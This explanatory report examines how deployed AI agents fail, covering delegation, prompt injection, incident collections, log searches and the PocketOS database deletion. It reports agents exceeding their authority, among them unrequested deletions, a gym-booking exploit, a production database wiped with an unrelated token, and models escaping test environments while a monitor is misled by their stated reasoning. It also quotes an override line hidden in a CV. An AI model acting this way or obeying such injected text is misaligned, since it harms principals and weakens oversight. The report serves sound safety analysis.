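# How deployed AI agents fail: delegation, trust in outside parties, and how failures are observed and classified

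## Deployed agents, the people they act for, and what counts as a failure

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions over many steps, using tools such as an email account, a web browser, or a company's files or bank account. It can pay an overdue bill rather than just explain it, as a chatbot would. People and organisations now use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and book appointments, often with nobody watching the individual steps, so a mistake can delete a file or lose money. Some of these mistakes begin when someone gives an agent authority without saying how far it goes. Others begin when an agent follows instructions from a person, document or tool that it should not have taken instructions from.

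How much freedom agents get varies a good deal. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) asked industry representatives what their organisations were running in mid-2026. The two main patterns were agents for staff, such as coding assistants, whose output a person or a test can check, and tightly restricted customer-facing agents, which extract data from forms or answer queries from a handbook. Private users give agents more freedom. Many run general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that links a model of the user's choice to the user's own accounts, and they don't need approval from a risk department.

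### How an agent works

The language model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else and supplies the model's tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Reid and colleagues describe the resulting cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes how a model uses tools. The harness lists the available tools in a message to the model, and the model generates a message addressed to one of them. The harness runs that tool, adds the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. For the model, then, making a payment differs from making a remark mainly in where the message is addressed. The full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results,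 is called a trajectory.

The harness also provides continuity from one run to the next. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of agents with email accounts and chat channels, explains how OpenClaw does this with ordinary text files. Some files hold the agent's operating instructions, its persona and a profile of its user, and the harness inserts them into the model's context (the text the model works from) on every turn. Others hold long-term memory and daily logs. The agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. If a stranger gets a sentence into one of these files, it can therefore keep affecting the agent long after the conversation that produced it.

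A run can also start without a person. By default, OpenClaw prompts the model every thirty minutes to go through a checklist and handle anything that needs attention. It can also launch jobs at set times, such as a briefing at seven each morning. But Shapira and colleagues found that, in February 2026, scheduled jobs often failed to start, and their agents mostly went back to a human for detailed instructions even after the researchers had told them to act alone.

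### Who the parties are

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the legal sense of "agent" from the American Law Institute. In this sense, an agent acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both have agreed to the arrangement. For an AI agent, the principal is the person or organisation whose task it carries out. Delegation means handing over that task together with the authority to do it. The authorization scope is what the principal has allowed, which may be far less than what the agent can technically do.

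Other parties also shape the agent's behaviour. The provider trains the model and sets limits that businesses and users cannot lift. A business may build a product on the model and add its own instructions, and the user then types the request. OpenAI ranks instructions in roughly that order, so a developer's rule overrides a user's request. Anthropic counts all three parties as "principals" of its Claude models. Shapira and colleagues instead distinguish the owner, who configures the agent and can withdraw its permissions, from non-owners, meaning everyone else who deals with it. The narrow sense of principal works better for judging a failure, because a provider may forbid certain payments even though the agent is not paying the provider's invoices.

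An agent can also delegate, acting as an orchestrator that divides up a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called subagents. Reid and colleagues saw this mostly in coding products, where one agent starts several workers in parallel. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. An outside party is anyone with no authority to give the agent orders, such as a supplier, the author of a web page or another company's agent, though it may have information the agent needs.

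### Why authority is hard to establish

Nothing inside a language model enforces that last rule. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has carried out an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its principal had given them.

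Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers can prevent by passing a customer's input in a form that the database will never execute as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to keep data separate from commands, because it receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and Shapira and colleagues go further and call it a structural feature of these systems.

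Providers also try other ways to separate a principal's instructions from other text. In OpenAI's scheme, the harness, not the model, labels each message with its source, and text from tools or inside quotation marks has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. This surely helps, but the model learns the rule in training and can break it. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document that sets out these rules. The labels also record only the channel by which a text arrived, which is not enough to establish whether the text expresses the principal's wishes. A genuine request from the principal may arrive through the email tool, and a user's message may contain a web page that the user pasted in without reading. OpenClaw's instructions name the agent's owner, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the model cannot verify the claim,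 and that in practice their agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most coercively.

Even when an agent has correctly identified the person it acts for, it may not know what that person has allowed. Conventional software uses permission tables to specify which files each account may open, but a request in ordinary language leaves most of its limits unstated. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects, which is reasonable but leaves much to the agent's judgement. Permissions in the harness rarely supply the missing limits, because organisations tend to set them generously. As Zhang and colleagues put it, being able to delete the files in a workspace is not the same as having permission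 to delete them. The agent can always escalate, that is, stop and ask the principal before continuing, but each question takes up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

### The confused deputy

The standard name for one consequence, the "confused deputy", predates language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and which also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it, using its own permission to do something the customer was not permitted to do.

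Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. Banning writes to the whole directory would block people with legitimate access to it, and checking for the name of the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, and no way to mark which one an action relied on. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The customer supplies a token for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing records cannot send output there.

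The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by cyber-security agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical example of this pattern in agents. An organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. A user outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow the deletion regardless of who asks.

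David C accepts the comparison but thinks that better design, which could fix Hardy's compiler, can't fix a language model. The model is "inherently confusable", so the designer has to limit the harm its confusion can do. One rule David C recommends, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing someone's information should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. The rule is appealingly simple, but it also means that no single agent may both read incoming invoices and pay them, a job many businesses would like to give it.

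### What counts as a failure

Zhang and colleagues open with Emily, a fictional office worker who asks an agent to go through her inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some emails. Emily checks and finds that she has lost only promotional emails.

Whether an agent could do the task, whether anyone came to harm, and whether the agent stayed within what its principal wanted are separate questions. Emily's agent did the task and harmed nobody, but it failed her because it deleted the promotions when she had asked for suggestions so that she could decide. This was a failure even if she would have deleted them anyway. The outcome was harmless partly because of what happened to be in the inbox, and the same conduct on another day could have lost her a contract.

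The distinction also matters in measurement. Zhang and colleagues put four models through 286 simulated tasks and judged each run against an authorization contract, a written statement of what would complete the task and what would exceed the agent's authority. Agents completed 6,327 of 6,864 runs, and in 19.1% of the completed runs they also did something outside their authority. Of all the overstepping, 36.6% came in tasks where it caused no direct harm to safety or privacy. That share depends partly on the mix of tasks the researchers built, but a test for damage alone would have missed all of these cases. An agent can also overstep and still fail to complete its task. One agent, looking for a quarterly target figure, searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

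*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an employee of an Australian AI company asked OpenClaw, running Claude, for a place in a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software and used it to book classes months earlier than the system normally allowed. It also removed another person from a waiting list, which the user had never requested. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agent could not undo the removal. Although the agent succeeded in booking classes, this case counts as an incident, meaning a documented event in which a deployed agent caused harm or acted against its principal's wishes.

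This report does not cover some related problems. An agent that cannot do a task and says so does not yet have the capability. An agent that faithfully carries out a harmful order from its own principal is being misused, and OpenAI also lists misuse separately from misunderstood goals and botched execution. The 2026 incidents in which models left laboratory test environments concern the containment of models under test, whereas this report covers agents in ordinary use.

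### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented case. The office manager of a small firm tells an agent to pay the routine supplier invoices that arrive by email. The manager has in mind known suppliers and sums below £2,000, but mentions neither condition, and the bank connection permits payments of up to £20,000 to any account. One morning an email arrives that appears to come from the firm's paper supplier. It contains an invoice for £1,400 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. In fact a fraudster wrote it. Authority or trust changes hands at each of these points:

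1. The manager delegates the task. The authorization scope hangs on the word "routine", while the technical limit is ten times what the manager has in mind.
2. The harness starts the run at eight o'clock. An instruction from last month still supplies the authority, and nobody is at a desk to answer a question.
3. The email enters the context. Its sender is an outside party, yet the agent has to take invoices from outside parties seriously or it cannot do the job at all.
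4. The agent, now an orchestrator, passes the attached PDF to a subagent to extract the amount and the account number. Reading a PDF requires no power to pay. If the subagent has the bank connection anyway, an instruction hidden in the file has a second route to the money.
5. The subagent returns two numbers. Unless their provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, travels with them, the orchestrator cannot tell that the account number comes from the email and not from the firm's own supplier list.
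6. A checking tool from another software company replies that the account exists and is active. This is true, and says nothing about whose account it is.
7. The agent orders the payment. The bank receives valid credentials and pays, and someone with no access to the firm's money has moved £1,400 of it. The agent has been Hardy's deputy.
8. The agent saves the new account number to memory, where next month's run will find it among the agent's own notes.
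9. The agent tells the manager that it has paid the routine invoices. The manager now relies on that sentence, unless someone opens the trajectory or the real supplier calls to ask for its money.

Small changes to the facts would change the verdict. If the agent had been unable to read the PDF and had left the invoice for the manager with a note, the failure would have been only one of inability. If it had paid a genuine £4,000 bill for new desks, the firm would have lost nothing, but the agent would still have made a decision that the manager meant to make personally. The case would be harder to classify if the paper supplier really had changed banks. The right company would then have received the right sum on the right day, but only because the agent redirected the firm's money on the basis of an email it had no way to check.

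## Gathering evidence of how agents fail in use

In the invoice example, the firm could lose £1,400 without noticing. Evidence of how agents fail generally depends on somebody looking for it. Researchers attack agents that they have set up themselves, editors collect public accounts of incidents, and developers search their own logs. Users complain when they notice something, and engineers rebuild old failures as tests. Few of the resulting numbers measure the rate at which agents fail, though any of them could be mistaken for it.

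### Attacking agents in a live trial

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents in February 2026 and left them running around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the researchers' own. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, OpenClaw's usual memory files and access to Discord, a group-chat service where they communicated with their owners, other people and each other. They could also run any command on their machines through a shell, in some cases with administrator rights, and the harness did not limit their use of tools.

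In a small opening exercise, the agents received the names of people in the laboratory and had to find their addresses and send them a greeting. The rest of the trial was unscripted. Over two weeks, twenty volunteer AI researchers tried to make the agents fail by impersonating people, wasting the agents' resources or planting instructions in material the agents would read. Shapira and colleagues described eleven failures, including an agent that disabled its own email client to protect a stranger's secret, and five attacks that did not work.

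The main advantage of working this way is that researchers don't have to know in advance what to test for. Some failures happened without an attacker. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had specified when to stop. Getting that instruction right took several days. The researchers also controlled the accounts and machines, so they could compare what an agent reported doing with the state of the mailbox, which someone reading about an incident in the news can't do.

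The trial was not designed to estimate failure rates, and its figures can't be used to estimate them. The researchers chose which eleven cases to write up, and the volunteers chose the attacks and could press them as hard as they liked. The trial also can't be used to compare the two models. The Kimi agents shared one Discord server and the Claude agents another, with different owners, so a difference in conduct might have come from the people and other agents on each server. An upgrade to OpenClaw on 10 February also changed the software partway through.

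In a later version of the study, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. According to those recommendations, the agents are not meant for use by several people at once, and people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers had also loosened the default settings. One could fairly object that the failures came from using the product against its instructions, though this objection has less force for attacks that arrive by email, since any agent with an inbox can receive messages from strangers. The study is also limited by the age of its models. Anthropic has since released newer ones, so a failure from February 2026 is a good reason to try the same attack on a current agent, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

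### What a clean test still allows

One failure is enough to prove that an agent can fail in a particular way. Shapira and colleagues rely on this, and note that showing a system is robust, by contrast, takes a lot of evidence.

If an agent fails a task with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore complete 300 trials without a failure about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Because this is just under 5%, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can reject a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. The tester can't reject a rate of 0.9%, because an agent with that rate would complete all 300 trials without a failure about 7% of the time.

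Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a test with no failures cannot rule out. This rate is very close to 3 divided by *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000.

These limits allow more failures than they seem to. An agent that pays 40 invoices a month handles 480 a year, and at a failure rate of 1% it has a 99% chance of getting at least one wrong. Attackers increase the risk because they can keep trying. If each fraudulent email independently has a 1% chance of working, a fraudster who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one payment.

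The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure and that the trials resemble the agent's actual work. If the person checking the results catches only half of the failures, the true rate could still be about 2% after 300 trials with no failure detected. And if all 300 trials use the same invoice, they give very little evidence about how the agent will handle one from another supplier.

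A failure rate is easy to state when someone has counted the trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The institute had given the model a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate should not be applied to agents doing different work, such as booking meetings.

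### Collecting incidents

Incident collections are the main public sources on what happens to people who use agents for their own purposes, which a trial can't show. Most of these collections cover all kinds of AI.

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors give each event an incident ID and attach news stories and other documents about it, which they call reports. They do not adjudicate every factual claim, and "reportedly" appears in most of the headlines on agents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that submissions about risks that had not yet harmed anyone piled up in the review queue, and that the editors now class such risks separately as "issues". A known weakness in an agent may therefore be missing from the incident list because nobody has exploited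 it.

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The number of reports roughly doubled, which may be because AI did more harm, more people were using it, or journalists were paying more attention.

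Counting incidents instead of reports removes some of this problem, but editors still have to decide what counts as one incident. On the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page, one post by Anthropic in July 2026 became three incidents, each with sixteen reports. In one of the three, a model attacked the same company in four separate runs, which the editors entered as a single incident. Another entry, with only one report, concerns an OpenClaw agent that allegedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. Yue's case is surely more relevant to someone who runs an office agent, but ranking incidents by coverage would put it near the bottom.

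AIAAIC, another general collection, is broader than the AI Incident Database because it includes controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Neither requires its editors to record how independently an agent acted or what triggered the failure, although the AI Incident Database has optional fields for some of this.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to fill this gap. They searched seventeen kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Software flagged candidates that might describe the same event, using shared identifiers, links, dates and similar titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed at least one working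 link and a word-for-word quotation that established the event. The team excluded another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source for them.

The curator then coded each record for what the agent did, what triggered it, how the event became public and whether anyone came to harm. Two cases from 2025 show why Kumar and colleagues keep the last two apart. A coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. Researchers, meanwhile, showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but no customer is known to have lost any. The registry includes both and marks only the first as realised harm. Over the whole collection, harm depends heavily on how the event came to light:

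| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. This figure can't be used as the rate of harm among all agent failures, because it depends on how failures become public. Security researchers publish weaknesses before anyone exploits them, while a failure without an attacker usually becomes public because it has already done damage. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall even if agents were no safer.

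A few prolific publishers can also change the share of records that involve realised harm. That share is 24% among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336, none with realised harm, and excluding them raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Autonomy may well make agents' failures more harmful, but the registry's records can't establish it. Among the same 336 records, 8% of those on assistants involve realised harm, compared with 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But the records on assistants are mostly weaknesses that researchers disclosed, while more than half of those on fully autonomous agents are real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group the same mix of disclosure routes, this time across the whole registry, the shares lay between 34% and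 45% and did not rise steadily with autonomy. These adjusted figures are rough because some of the groups are tiny.

None of these collections includes a count of the occasions on which nothing went wrong. The AI Incident Database presents aviation as a model, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Agents have no public equivalent of passenger miles, such as the number of tasks they carried out. Even in aviation, voluntary reports alone aren't enough to calculate rates, and Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA says this about its own reporting system.

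The registry also has weaknesses. The team searched in English, and the second person checking the labels could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two coders working separately would agree. The team also discloses a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. These weaknesses matter little for establishing whether a kind of failure has ever happened, because readers can check the links and quotations, but they matter more for the proportions.

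### Searching the developer's logs

Developers have records that incident collections lack, including trajectories in which nothing went wrong and those in which something went wrong but nobody noticed. Anthropic's 2026 review of its own transcripts is the largest search of such records described here. It began with models that reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, but the method would be much the same for agents in ordinary use.

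Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, from a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. This first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a batch, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them.

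Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million, roughly one in fifty. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This result is reassuring about a narrow question. The 481 million came from evaluations, training environments, subagent logs "and more", and Anthropic does not list customers' sessions among them, so this was not a check of agents in production. The first stage would also have missed an agent that deleted the wrong file on its own machine if nothing in the transcript suggested internet access. And the result covers only cases as bad as the original four. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several kinds of milder cases that the company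 found when it looked for them, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a fee or access token to reach data. That review also covers the company's internal use of Claude and was still under way at the time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the October report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

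Even when the numbers are public, the right denominator for a failure rate isn't obvious. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven runs in the four incidents by 481 million gives one in 69 million, but the lower rate doesn't reflect better behavior by the models. The useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had both a way out and a reason to take it, which Anthropic doesn't give. The same outside partner built the tests that led to all four incidents.

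Anyone searching for failures also needs to estimate what the search misses. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors over incidents it already knew about. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this claim. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. In another incident, the monitor flagged the agent's behavior only because the agent had written about the harm it was causing, so removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss it. Anyone who plans to rely on an automated search should first test it on known failures, with and without the agent's reasoning.

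Preventing failures also makes them harder to count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, announced at the end of August, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs. Blocked attempts won't appear in a count of incidents, so if the count falls afterwards, someone will have to look at the attempts to find out whether the models have improved.

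Transcripts are better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, largely because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. By September Anthropic had decided that Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic was investigating its own product both times. It has since agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation, which is more useful than another internal one.

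A firm that runs its own agent can pick 300 runs at random and have a person compare each transcript with what the agent actually changed. This is simpler than filtering millions of transcripts, and few methods come as close to measuring failure in use. If the reviewer finds no failures, and would have noticed one, the firm can put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate in its own work.

### Asking the people who use agents

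Logs do not record what the user intended. A log may show that an agent deleted forty emails, but only the user who asked for a tidy inbox can say whether those forty should have been deleted. Users' accounts are therefore the best evidence on some questions about what an agent was authorized to do, even though they are weak evidence of how often failures occur.

People can report only what they notice. When Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, the two it reached had not detected the activity. An ordinary user has fewer means of detection than a company with a security team, and often relies on the agent's own summary of its work. Users are also more likely to report dramatic damage. The AI Incident Database includes a report of a founder who lost most of the files in a Mac's home directory. Few people would probably report an agent that archived a few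 newsletters without asking, although Zhang and colleagues found that harmless overstepping was common in their simulations. Studies of user reports, such as MANDATE, include only cases that people thought worth reporting.

A survey improves on this by also asking people who have had no trouble. It still yields a share of people, which is easy to confuse with a share of tasks. If an agent fails once in a thousand tasks and each user gives it 500 tasks a year, about 39% of users will see at least one failure in the year. A headline that four in ten users had experienced a failure would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that the agent was very unreliable. To calculate a rate per task, researchers also have to ask people how many tasks they hand over, which people may not remember. Surveys are probably more useful for finding out what agents are doing and with what permissions,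 as Reid and colleagues did with industry representatives. The incident collections need that kind of information for a denominator.

### Rebuilding real failures as tests

Once someone has described a failure in enough detail, an engineer can recreate it in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can do no real damage. The engineer can then run the same situation hundreds of times, on different models, changing one detail at a time, which allows comparisons that no collection of incidents can provide.

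Anthropic did this with its own incidents. One test gave models a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the tested behaviours around 30% of the time. This is good evidence that the newer models behave better in this test, but much weaker evidence that they would go wrong 30% of the time in the real situation, because they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would, so the 30% figure could be too high or too low.

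The number of distinct situations matters at least as much as the number of runs. In another test, Anthropic put its models through twelve scenarios five times each, for sixty runs per model. If all sixty runs in such a test were independent and free of failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5% under the rule from earlier. But if the scenario largely decides the outcome, the five repeats add almost no information, so the tester effectively has twelve trials and the limit rises to about 22%. Readers can miss this difference when benchmark results give only the total number of runs.

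A large test suite can also cover little of what goes wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that pairs 62 attacks with 17 tools a user might call. In every case, the attack is an instruction hidden in a tool's output. By their mapping, the cases cover three of the registry's twelve kinds of system, and none resembles its 92 failures without an attacker, such as an agent that ran a destructive command unprompted. An agent could therefore score perfectly on InjecAgent and still wipe a database without being attacked. Testing for such failures means changing the workload, the permissions or the state of the system.

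Real cases are a good source of such tests, but the number of cases of each kind in a registry shouldn't guide how many tests that kind gets. Real cases also cover only failures that have already happened. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A live trial with inventive people is still the better way to find the next such gap, and a sandbox is better for measuring it once someone has found it.

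### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what someone needs to know, and often on whose agent it is:

| Question | Best evidence | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Can this agent fail in this way? | A live trial, or one targeted attempt | A failed attack proves little |
| Has this kind of failure harmed anyone? | Incident collections, with demonstrations left out | Many failures never become public |
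| How often does the agent fail at a defined task? | Repeated sandbox runs across many different scenarios | The rate belongs to those scenarios |
| Is the new version safer than the old one? | The same sandbox tests on both | Either version may recognise the test |
| How often does it fail in our own work? | A random sample of trajectories, checked against what changed | The checker will miss some failures |
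| Did it do what the principal wanted? | The principal's account, read alongside the trajectory | People report what they notice |

The manager can start with little effort by sending one forged email about a change of bank account to a copy of the invoice agent that cannot move money. If the copy tries to pay, the manager has enough reason to keep the real agent away from the bank account, and can skip the other 299 trials until someone has fixed the agent.

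## Tracing one incident back to its causes

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run bookings and payments. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, replied with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on which command deleted the database, but they disagree about why it could do so much damage.

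Anyone investigating an incident like this should preserve the records first, then build a timeline and find the first wrong step. After that, they should ask what made that step possible and what let the damage spread. Investigators who start from the damage tend to find the last thing that went wrong, which may not be the most useful thing to fix.

### Preserving the records

Someone should stop the agent and copy everything before repairing anything or asking the agent what happened. An agent like OpenClaw can edit its own memory and instructions, so even a conversation about the incident can change the evidence. Repairs also alter the evidence. Railway changed its software within days, so anyone testing it in May would have found a 48-hour delay on deletions that had been immediate in April. Revoking a misused credential is urgent, but someone should first write down what it permitted.

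Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the necessary records into three groups:

- **Activity logs** hold everything that went into and came out of the model and each part of the harness, including prompts, files or web pages, written reasoning, actions and times. Separate logs for each part help because the model may have worked properly with bad input. A coding agent can miss a bug, for example, because the harness didn't pass on all the error messages.
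- **System documentation** covers the exact versions of the model and harness, their settings and any recent changes. An engineer needs these to rebuild the incident.
- **Tool information** covers what each tool could do, what the agent tried to do with it, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before, during and after.

Only some of this belongs in an incident report. Ezell and colleagues propose that the report name the model version and the tools, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. They would store these logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation begins, and set a longer one from the start for riskier uses, such as letting an agent buy things from a user's account.

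The default retention period may be short. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. In the invoice example, the real paper supplier might wait six weeks before asking for its money, so the firm would need its own copy of the log.

Public incident databases rarely include such records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task" but cites no log.

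### Three classes of cause

Aviation investigators look beyond a pilot's mistake to the supervision and organisation behind it. Ezell and colleagues apply the same idea to agents and group the causes into three classes.

System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data and feedback, the training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use. They include how someone worded the task, which tools and permissions the agent had, and what information it met. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in what the agent did under these conditions, and can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action. The term describes behaviour and does not assume the agent has a human-like mind.

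In the invoice example, the forged email, the vague word "routine" and the £20,000 payment limit are contextual factors. A harness that loses track of where an account number came from is a system factor. Identifying the cognitive error requires details found only in the trajectory. If the agent never noticed that the number differed from the one on the supplier list, it failed at observation. If it noticed but took the change for a routine update, it failed at understanding. If it labelled the email suspicious and paid anyway, it failed at decision-making. The firm loses £1,400 in every case, but displaying the two numbers more clearly would help only with the failure of observation.

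Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, and factors in the other two classes help produce them. An investigator who stops at "the agent made a bad decision" misses most of what the firm could change. The classes overlap, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor in whichever class best points to a remedy. This makes sense for fixing problems, but two investigators could classify the same incident differently, which makes totals across many incidents hard to compare.

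The framework generates hypotheses that still need evidence. Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data with a crafted email. They established from public information that the harness had neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. But they could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer labels on outside text might fix the first problem but not the second.

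### The PocketOS timeline

Sometime before April, Crane created an API token, a string of characters that lets software give commands to an online service. Crane made it to add and remove web domains for PocketOS, and it remained in a file on a PocketOS machine.

On the Friday afternoon, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. By Crane's account, it decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. It looked for a token, found the one for domains in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, the live one customers depended on. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

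Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

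In the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) writes that Crane announced on Sunday that the data was back. Cooper later said that Railway had restored it within 30 minutes of the two making contact.

Even good secondary accounts need checking against the original ones. Leib dates the deletion to Saturday, the day Crane's post appeared, and in one place describes Cursor as Railway's code editor. The second mistake conflates two companies whose roles an investigator has to separate. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery with Monday's date, probably because of time zones. A timeline built from several companies' logs should convert all timestamps to one time zone.

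### The first wrong step

A useful test is to find the first action that the principal would have stopped if watching. The agent's first mistake was probably to search for another credential after it ran into a mismatched one, because nobody had given it the token it found and used for this job. But coding agents read files all the time, and this one may simply have come across the token. In that case, the first mistake was the command that both presented the token and ordered the deletion. The trajectory should show which happened, but neither Crane nor Railway published it.

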